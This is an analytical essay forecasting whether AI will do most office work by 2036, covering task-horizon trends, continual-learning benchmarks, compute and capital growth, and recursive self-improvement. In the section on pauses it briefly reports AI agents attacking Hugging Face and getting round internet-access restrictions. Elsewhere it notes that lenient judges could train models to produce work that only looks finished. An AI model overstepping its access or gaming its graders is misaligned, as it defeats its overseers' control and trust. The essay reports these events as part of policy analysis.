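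OpenAI's published rates show how he could be right even though its agents improved so much. If we assume the two groups of tasks take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's curve through both success rates, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of a year and a half.

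The slow growth at 80% is much less certain than the fast growth at 50%, because estimating it requires extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group. If agents had completed 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the same calculation would put the 80% horizon at under 6 minutes in March and show it almost tripling by October. Naam works from more detailed data, but a few months of figures from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, are a poor basis for estimating a long-term rate.

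Much of the present gap arises because METR times people new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates concern people who already know it. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and dividing 33 by those figures leaves an unexplained factor of roughly two to seven. Naam accepts a tenfold difference, which leaves a factor of about three. His benchmark figure is also a projection, equivalent to nearly nine hours at 80% success, whereas METR measured about three hours for Mythos Preview in the spring. Newer models have probably improved on that, but the full factor of 33 is still not a measured difference between tests and work.

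A fixed allowance for insiders' knowledge couldn't explain a lasting difference in growth rates, because the gap would keep widening. Such a difference could arise if developers train mainly on tasks like those in the tests, or if the last failures on short tasks come from missing information that a better model can't supply. Growth could also become faster than either trend if AI speeds up its own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic and estimated progress there at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

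Starting from Naam's 16 minutes, the horizon must double at least every 13 months for agents to do month-long real tasks with 80% success by the end of 2036. The five-month doubling time from the rough calculation at 50% success is easily fast enough. With the year-and-a-half doubling time at 80% success, agents would reach this level in 2041.

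## Abilities that further training may not supply

Agents could stay on METR's trend for years and still fail in an accounts department if the job depends on an ability that more training of the same kind doesn't improve. Sceptics most often cite learning on the job as such an ability.

### Six months in the post

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, describes spending over a hundred hours on small AI tools for his podcast. The models were mediocre at tidying transcripts and choosing clips, but it bothered him more that they never got better. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about his taste and audience. He compares teaching a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils. The teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next, who has to play from the instructions alone. Nobody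 would learn the saxophone that way, however good the instructions became.

He accepts that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one and replaces its bad paragraphs with his own, its suggestions improve after about four paragraphs. But the model loses what it learned when the session ends, and summaries preserve only some of this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes undid an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

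Amodei answered him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He thinks broad training may be enough when combined with a long context window, the text a model can take into account at once. He said a million words would take a person days or weeks to read, and that programmers rarely complain that Claude is unfamiliar with their code, because it reads the code. Patel objected that code is an unusually complete written memory, which most jobs lack. Amodei replied that, even so, the model gets from its context what a new programmer takes months to learn.

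Suppose an accounts employee reads and writes 10,000 words a day. A context window of one million tokens (word fragments) holds about 750,000 words, or fifteen working weeks of her correspondence. That volume is manageable, and longer windows would hold more. A bigger problem is information missing from the correspondence, such as a discount that a salesperson agreed by phone.

### Measuring the substitutes

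Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared how systems did on a series of related problems with and without memory of the earlier ones. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels, and scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it needs. Halfway through, a reorganisation renames some of the tables. The measure of learning is

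(score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has captured a quarter of the possible improvement. That is about what the best system managed across six fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its whole history in view, reached 25.4%. (It is hard to say how poor this is without knowing how much a person would gain from the same problems.)

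Specialised memory software mostly did no better than keeping the full history. GPT-5.4 captured 20.1% with its full history and 7.8% when it kept its own notes, while Mem0, a program that extracts and retrieves memories automatically, reached 20.2%. Agents often kept wrong early guesses or outdated facts. Other tests had similar results. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compared 15 memory methods and found none that worked well in every setting. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system running on DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.656 on a test of long conversations, against 0.666 for the same model given the full conversation.

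These results fit Amodei's argument fairly well, since context length is the easiest of the substitutes to extend. But the series in Asawa and colleagues' test contained only tens of problems, far fewer than an employee faces in six months.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an agent reviews bug fixes for a computer chip, then must use its findings to diagnose a fault, patch the design, get security approval and warn customers. With feedback and one chance to revise, the best system (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) passed 47.7% of assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks.

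The 47.7% is low partly because an agent that fails one assignment never reaches the later ones, which then count as failures. The published pass rates imply that Opus 5 passed about 76% of the assignments it reached. Its pass rate on the later ones it reached was between 66% and 85%, with no steady decline, although the agents that got that far were probably doing the easier tasks. These results don't show that experience helped. To test that, researchers would have to run the same agent with its memory wiped before each task, a comparison that the paper proposes but doesn't report.

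### Retraining from experience

A developer could also retrain the model every week on what its copies had learned at work. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a version of this idea from the researcher Beren Millidge, in which agents do jobs and send what they learn back to a central model. If this worked, AI would have an advantage over people, because one copy's experience could benefit all the others. But training a neural network on new material can overwrite what it learned before, a problem researchers had described by 1989. Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that changes its own settings, so their results don't show how far this approach could go.

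Patel doubts that ordinary retraining can teach a model the small judgements a job requires. He recalls a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. But the answer depended on how her laboratory prepared its slides, and no laboratory will build a separate training programme for every such judgement. A person learns such judgements from a few remarks by a colleague.

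This seems to be the strongest argument against an early arrival of AGI, but it is weaker against arrival by 2036. Patel, the objection's best-known advocate, expects the problem to be solved by about then. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and in December he wrote that it might take another five to ten years.

### Work that nobody can score quickly

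Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards its better attempts, so it requires a way to identify which attempts were better. In one common version, the model tries a task eight times, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If three attempts pass, the average score is 0.375. The procedure subtracts this average from each score, giving +0.625 for a pass and −0.375 for a failure, and makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight attempts get the same score, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

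It is hard to train an AI to write an effective email to a supplier who has overcharged. Finding out whether the email worked may take three weeks, the reply depends on much besides the wording, and nobody can send eight versions to the same supplier. Long tasks add to the difficulty because, as Patel points out, an agent practising a two-hour job has to work the full two hours before it gets a score.

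Developers can fill the gap with a rubric, a list of requirements that another model checks. Writing rubrics is laborious. For *Continual Learning Exam*, more than 50 experts wrote 16,125 requirements for 600 assignments, about 27 per assignment. The AI judge agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements, but an assignment passes only if it meets every one. If the disagreements were independent, the judge would match people on all 27 only about 42% of the time. Its verdicts on whole assignments must be more reliable than that, because a submission that misses ten requirements still fails if the judge gets one of them wrong. In close cases, however, a single error can change the verdict, and training depends on ranking attempts that are close.

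A lenient judge is more harmful in training than in testing, because training teaches the model to produce whatever the judge approves. A model trained with a judge as lenient as the one tried on the Remote Labor Index could learn to produce work that only looks finished.

Rubrics also require someone who knows in advance what a good result is. The experts had to give each requirement a single, unambiguous outcome, which is possible for a payment file but hardly possible for the decision to let a good customer pay late again.

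None of this would matter much if skills carried over from scored work to other work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI's agents do better at communication than at several kinds of software work, although the communication tasks may be shorter. Models have improved at designing tests for METR but have not yet produced a useful one. So some skills do transfer, but nobody has measured the rate well. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure this gap are rather odd experiments, such as a real café where an AI manager deals with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

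Patel sees a contradiction in developers paying other companies to build practice environments where models learn to use a browser or make financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn such things on the job, he argues, the money is wasted, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. He grants that for common tools, teaching a skill once and copying it is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately, but he thinks most jobs need too many skills specific to one company. He also cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more compute to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Models have improved so much since then that either the estimate was too high or developers have found much more efficient ways to train.

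### Unfamiliar games

Office workers also have to handle situations nobody prepared them for. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, isolates this ability by giving a system an abstract, turn-based game without instructions. The system must explore, work out the rules and goal, and then plan. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so blind trial and error gains few points. About 500 members of the public played the games to provide the human baseline.

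When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on a second one. The 99.9% was more widely reported, and many reports compared it with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the 7.8% came from the standard set-up, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison.

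The set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised this set-up for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The second set-up keeps the reasoning and condenses long histories, as OpenAI's own products do.

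| Model and reasoning effort | Games | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Semi-private | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Better memory improved Astra's results more than any amount of extra reasoning did. The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models from different developers, because they were all tested under the same conditions. The higher figure better reflects what an employer would buy.

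ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, even after AI could finish the games. That prediction failed within six months, when Astra, at maximum effort and with the memory features, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The human standard is also lower than it sounds, because although people can solve every game, OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

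A rise this fast makes it hard to argue that language models can't adapt to anything new. Developers may have trained on similar games after seeing the public examples, but they hadn't seen the games used to score Astra. Still, the games are much more clearly defined than office work. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same position always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. The player doesn't need to remember anything after a game ends. ARC Prize itself does not claim that Astra is AGI.

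### The wrong kind of program?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks a program that predicts the next fragment of text can't build a proper model of the world or plan within it. He wants developers to train systems to predict what happens in video and other sensory data. Gary Marcus doubts that neural networks alone will ever reason dependably, and wants to combine them with explicit symbols and rules.

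Some of their more specific claims have failed. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that no model trained on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could answer questions about situations like this. He has also argued that small errors must multiply until they ruin any long output, but agents now finish tasks that take people most of a day, because they can notice and correct their mistakes.

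Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. In 2020, he and Ernest Davis had shown that GPT-3 predicted a person would die from drinking cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it. Newer models don't make that mistake, but his broader complaint, that models give wrong answers with full confidence, has held up much better. Astra's games also give some support to his case for symbolic reasoning. The model recorded the games' rules in a compact algebraic shorthand, and in a separate trial with coding tools it wrote its own maze solver. This is a kind of symbolic reasoning, though the network came up with the symbols itself.

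Other sceptical claims are still open. The researcher Andrej Karpathy judges agents by whether one would hire them as an employee or intern. Willison quotes his verdict from October 2025 in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*: "Currently, of course they can't." OpenAI now claims to have a research intern, though its agents still fail at most of the longer tasks. In June 2025 Patel bet against reliable computer use by the end of 2026. Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0 may include partial credit, so it doesn't settle the question.

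Many other researchers shared LeCun and Marcus's doubts. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that only a minority of researchers were confident in scaling alone, but it is weak evidence about office work in 2036, because AGI usually means something harder than doing most office work and new approaches may emerge by then. It is also unclear what would count as a new approach, since an agent that keeps its reasoning, writes tools and summarizes its own history is partly a larger version of an old system and partly something else.

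### Which gaps may need a new idea

Hassabis is far more optimistic about AGI than these critics, but he lists similar missing abilities. According to Tom's Guide, he told an interviewer in April 2026 that models lose track of information over long tasks and make elementary mistakes in logic despite solving hard problems. He also wants them to be more consistent and to learn continually.

Memory within a project looks like a matter of degree, since context windows can grow and changing two settings tripled a model's score on the games. Elementary mistakes are probably a matter of degree too, because models now get many of the sceptics' old examples right. Consistency is harder to classify. Success rates have risen, but agents that fail a task tend to fail it again, which suggests that they often lack something specific rather than failing by chance.

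Of these abilities, learning on the job is the most likely to need a new idea. A written note can record that a supplier always adds freight separately, but it is much less useful for teaching when to stop emailing and phone instead, which an employee may have learned from one awkward conversation. Reinforcement learning can't yet teach that kind of lesson either, from a single case where the result comes weeks later and nobody scores it. One discovery might therefore solve both learning on the job and training on unscored work, so it would be a mistake to multiply their chances as if they were independent. A new idea need not take decades. Patel counts about two years from GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, and considers even that slow for an idea that looks simple in hindsight.

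## Whether computing power, money and data can keep growing

Both METR's trend and the search for new ideas depend on resources that developers have multiplied every year. Progress has come from using more computing power to train and run models, better algorithms, and more reinforcement learning. If these inputs grow more slowly before 2036, AI will probably improve more slowly too.

### How fast the inputs are growing

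Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, finds that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Since 2018, most of the growth has come from running more chips at once, with smaller contributions from longer training runs and faster chips.

Better algorithms reach the same result with less computing, and forecasters usually count the saving as if it were extra compute. A common rough estimate is that "effective" compute, which combines this saving with actual compute, grows tenfold a year. Actual compute grows by a factor of four or five, which leaves a factor of 2 to 2.5 for algorithms. An error in either estimate would change that remainder. Researchers also need compute to test new algorithms, so if growth in compute slows, progress in algorithms could slow too.

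The amount of reinforcement learning used in training does not grow at a steady rate. In an early reasoning model, reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training. Developers could therefore use about a hundred times as much before it cost as much as the rest of the training and reached the budget limit described earlier.

The computing power available for running models depends on the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but this slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run agents grew faster, by 4.6-fold in a year, because it also depends on how efficiently the hardware runs them. Even so, demand appeared to be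 growing much faster than supply in May 2026.

### Chips, power and data up to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. The 2025 report extends the trend to about 10²⁹ operations, roughly 1,000 times the largest runs at the time. The two figures agree well, given that the first estimates what is possible and the second what will happen if growth continues. Neither report predicts AGI, and the later one says that nobody knows how much compute AGI would need.

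Chips impose a limit soon after 2030, because training runs have been growing faster than the stock of chips they use. In 2025 a leading run occupied about 2.5% of the world's AI capacity. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and capacity 2.3-fold, that share nearly doubles every year. A single run would occupy a fifth of world capacity by late 2028 and all of it by early 2031. (The share would rise a little more slowly if runs also became longer, but Epoch AI doubts they will grow much beyond a few months, since a very long run risks being overtaken by a later one with better chips and algorithms.)

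The leading developers have room to take a larger share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of it in 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but neither company's computing power can grow faster than the world's total indefinitely.

Chip manufacturers are still increasing output quickly. The total computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But each chip needs very fast memory beside the processor, and three companies make nearly all of it, so a memory shortage can delay chips that are otherwise ready.

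Electric power is hardest to supply when one training run needs it all in one place. Epoch AI and the power industry's research institute EPRI expect the largest runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. It projects that by June 2030 a leading machine will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts (quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*). By July 2026, AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Developers can ease the problem by spreading a run over several sites. So far, power has not stopped individual sites from growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

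Communication delays set another limit, called the latency wall. Many training steps must happen one after another, and extra chips cannot shorten the unavoidable delay in each step. Epoch AI did not expect this limit to prevent growth before 2030.

Data limit the growth of computing power less than once seemed likely. Training sets for language models have grown 2.7-fold a year, and at that pace developers could use up publicly available human writing before 2030. Images, audio and video might increase the supply of data tenfold, although models currently learn less well from them. Models can also generate their own training data. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 began its reasoning training with tens of millions of word fragments of human data and generated trillions.

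That method works best where a computer can check the answers. For an accounts department, the scarce data are records that link a decision to its result, such as whether a late payer who was given another month did pay. Computing power can't produce those records, so a shortage of them could slow the automation of office work even while training runs keep growing.

### Seven trillion dollars

After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Most of it pays for data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their combined plans at $720–740 billion at the end of October. The table extends the total at growth rates of 77% and 40% a year and compares it with the cash their businesses generate, assuming that cash grows 23% a year.

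| Year | Spending, growing 77% | Spending, growing 40% | Cash from operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year and might reach $145 trillion by 2030, so $7.1 trillion of spending by four companies would be about 5% of it. The world invests around a quarter of its output, in everything from houses to railways, so these four companies would account for nearly a fifth of all investment.

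They would also need enormous revenue. Google says that about 65% of its technical investment goes on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, and the rest on data centres, which last much longer. If the other companies have a similar mix and data centres last twenty years, depreciation on the 77% path would be about $2 trillion in 2030 alone, before electricity, staff or profit. That is about what 25 million full-time office employees earn in a year at $40 an hour.

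Press reports in the summer and autumn of 2026, based on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual revenue at nearly $70 billion and Anthropic's at over $65 billion. Their combined revenue would have to double every year to reach $2 trillion by 2030. That is conceivable, since the largest developers' revenue was growing two- to threefold a year when Epoch AI wrote its 2025 report. Other companies' customers also help to pay for data centres. But sustaining that growth would probably require AI to be doing a large amount of office work already.

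The companies have to pay for the buildings and chips before the revenue arrives, and this investment now takes nearly all the cash their businesses generate. In the first nine months of 2026 they invested $496.7 billion and generated $498 billion from operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a report on a Turkish financial site. The comparison excludes the cash they already hold. For a slightly larger group that includes Oracle, Epoch AI found capital spending growing about 70% a year and cash from operations growing 23%, but it cautions that the calculation excludes any extra cash the AI investment itself may generate.

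Big technology companies have turned to outside investors. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after their October results, even though Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Oracle and four of the companies in Epoch AI's group issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, and that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027.

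These sums are large enough to support further growth, but not at 77% a year for long. Fitzgerald expects spending of about $1 trillion in 2027, and Bank of America estimates up to $1.16 trillion, which would be growth of roughly 40% to 60%. Sustaining 77% growth through 2028 would require about $1.3 trillion from reserves or outside investors in that year alone. Growth will therefore probably slow in 2027 or 2028. If the companies invested all their operating cash in 2030 and raised another $500 billion, they could spend about $2 trillion that year, which would be growth of 29% a year from 2026.

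Computing capacity would still grow faster than spending, because chip performance per dollar rises about 30% a year. If spending grows 77% a year, capacity grows 2.3-fold, close to the measured rate. With 29% spending growth, capacity grows about 1.7-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes more than four years instead of less than three.

Epoch AI cites an economic model in which a large enough training run can automate all work, and the best level of AI investment rises to more than a tenth of world output. Investors might spend that much, and so avoid the slowdown, if AI were visibly close to doing most jobs. Very fast growth in spending after 2030 is therefore most likely if AGI has arrived or is about to.

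### Ord's argument about expensive gains

Developers might make up for slower growth in training runs with more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that this will be costly, because reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning, and improves answers of a fixed length much less. A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for the longer reasoning every time the model is used. Ord adds that growth in ordinary training on text has stalled, and concludes that AGI is further away than many people think.

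In one early example, most of the improvement came from letting the model reason for about 30 times as long. At the prices in the opening section, this would raise the cost of an attempt from $2 to $60. That is three times what the employee costs, so no firm would buy the system even though it would count as capable.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts much of this but argues that the dollar cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. If it fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), the $60 attempt would cost about $2.20 after three years. The paper adds that data on reinforcement learning are limited, and that developers have probably made the technique much more efficient since the first reasoning models.

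A company can also use expensive reasoning to train a better model. Epoch AI estimates that using ten times more computing for training can cut the computing needed to run a model at the same quality by roughly nine tenths. A company that uses 1 unit of computing to train its model and 100 to run it could instead use 10 for each, saving 81 units. Developers therefore have a strong reason to reduce the cost Ord describes, as long as they can still afford larger training runs.

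Models have improved rapidly since Ord wrote, which is evidence against a general slowdown but not against his claim that the gains are expensive. His argument best supports the prediction of a delay between the first system that can do office work and the first one cheap enough to buy.

### Why the chance may peak before 2030

Benjamin Todd argues that this decade is unusually important because the inputs can't keep growing so fast beyond about 2030. Either they produce something close to AGI by then, or progress slows for lack of compute and researchers. If he is right, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, assuming it hasn't already, is highest before 2030 and falls afterwards.

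A simple model shows how much a slowdown in compute growth could matter. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute brings a 10% chance of AGI, an invented figure. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the yearly chance is 6.7%, and the total reaches 24% by the end of 2030. If growth then drops to 1.7-fold, the yearly chance falls to 2.4%, and the total reaches 34% by the end of 2036, compared with 50% without the slowdown. In the slowdown case, if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the chance that it arrives in the remaining six years of the ten-year period is only about 14%.

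The real fall would probably be more gradual. Chips keep working for years after a company buys them, and researchers can use them to look for better algorithms. If AGI mainly needs a new idea about learning on the job, its date depends less on the size of the largest training run, so the chance of it arriving would vary less from year to year. AI that does research could also replace some of the missing inputs. These possibilities weaken Todd's argument but don't refute it, because very fast growth in compute has been one of the main reasons to expect rapid progress.

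### Pauses and pacing

Developers may also slow down by choice, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and tool use for its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but thezvi reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by early December. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer.

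Amodei called for a more general slowdown in September, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, and companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then seek a global agreement. He thought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

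Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists mandatory risk assessments, independent tests with government power to block a model, embedded evaluators, safety thresholds, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

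Only the voluntary parts have taken effect. Anthropic says it has moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outside evaluators, but thezvi finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that these evaluators do not have full employee-like access.

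Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original training date or the new one, and that the company kept releasing products throughout the autumn. Anthropic had disclosed in its October share prospectus a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

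Governments have been less enthusiastic. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the September proposal and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Two members of the US Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, want to ban superintelligence. Depending on how it limited training, such a ban might still allow a system that only matches a trained office employee.

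Measures on the present scale would hardly affect a 2036 deadline. Six weeks is about a third of METR's recent four-month doubling time. A compulsory wait for each new model would matter more. Suppose developers now take six months between models and the law adds 75 days in which they make no progress. Ten doublings would then take 57 months instead of 40. The actual delay would be shorter, because staff could keep working with the older model.

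Many forecasts leave out the possibility of a halt lasting many years. METR's trend line assumes that developers keep going, and Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year applies only if they don't slow down. If the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40% without a halt, a 10% chance of an effective worldwide halt that starts before AGI and lasts past 2036 lowers it to 36%.

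## Whether AI can speed up AI research

If computing power grows more slowly after 2028, developers can maintain the pace of progress by getting more out of each chip, and AI systems may do much of that work. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965, when he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Recursive self-improvement is the strongest reason to expect faster than gradual change. But an intelligence explosion wouldn't necessarily follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

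### When the loop accelerates

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured so that *A* doubles when a developer needs only half as much computing to train a model of a given ability. In the model, *A* grows at a proportional rate of

*k* × *L*ᵃ × *A*⁻ᵇ

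where *L* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* sets how much extra effort helps, and it falls below 1 if researchers tend to duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If both equal 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and doubling *A* halves it again.

With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows whenever *b* is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies that found this in software, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues and the other by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who also devised the prior in the second section. Software has kept improving steadily because companies have kept adding researchers and chips.

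If AI supplies the effort, so that *L* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A* raised to the power *a* − *b*. If *a* exceeds *b*, better software produces extra effort faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress accelerates. If *a* − *b* is 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and if it is −0.2, each takes 1.15 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 7.6 months, as it would if software improved threefold a year.

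| *a* − *b* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long | 44 months |
| 0 | The same | 76 months |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times as long | 153 months |

In the accelerating case, the model fits infinitely many doublings into less than five years. That is impossible, so some limit missing from the formula must slow progress before then. But even the slowing case yields a large improvement by 2036. The cases differ only modestly over the first few doublings, so it will be hard to tell from early data which one applies.

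We can roughly estimate the ratio *a*/*b* from past growth. When growth is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be about threefold a year, which gives a ratio of about 1, on the borderline. They also list other estimates of software progress, from 2.5-fold a year for one part of training to tenfold for the whole process, which would put the ratio between 0.8 and 2.1. These estimates are therefore too far apart to show whether *a* exceeds *b*.

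### How useful a better model has to be

The model also makes the strong assumption that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Better software produces a better AI model, and the loop depends on how much more research gets done with that model. Cunningham and colleagues measure this step with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On past data, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With *a*/*b* equal to 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort, or add about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

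Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at no more than about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with the first version of Claude Code, AI's effect on programmers' productivity was not clearly above zero. By the time of Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher, Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point, compounded. The staff's figure is probably too high, and it covers only human labour, one of several inputs to research. If labour accounts for a third of research, as one estimate of its share of costs suggests, the gain falls to about 3% per point.

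Another calculation, based on older data, equates a one-point gain on the index with running roughly 15% to 30% more copies of a model. At the upper figure, the loop would sustain itself only if about half of all research spending went to running AI researchers. At the lower figure, it could not sustain itself at all. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, but it is rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

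The gain per point is probably rising too, since GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-2 did. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining by September 2026 but might soon become so.

Below the threshold, AI still speeds up progress, but each boost fades. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, research effort triples every year, and AI doubles that effort once. The pace of software progress doubles immediately, but ideas run out sooner, and a year later the pace is only 20% above its old level. To keep progress at twice the old rate, AI's contribution has to keep growing.

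### Experiments and other bottlenecks

Some parts of research may not speed up however good the AI becomes. If a tenth of the work can't go faster, the whole project still takes at least a tenth of its original time, so the gain is at most tenfold. That would still fit ten years of research into one. If half the work can't go faster, the limit is twofold.

Experiments are the part of AI research that AI is least likely to speed up. An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but running it may take days on a large number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other development work, and 10% on final training runs.

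The dispute is over how far good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They might choose experiments better, run them at a smaller scale or notice sooner that one has failed. The last column of the table below shows the case where labour and computing can partly replace each other, labour counts for a third and the amount of computing is fixed.

| Research labour becomes | Total gain if a tenth of the work can't speed up | Total gain if half can't speed up | Total gain if labour can partly replace computing |
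|---|---|---|---|
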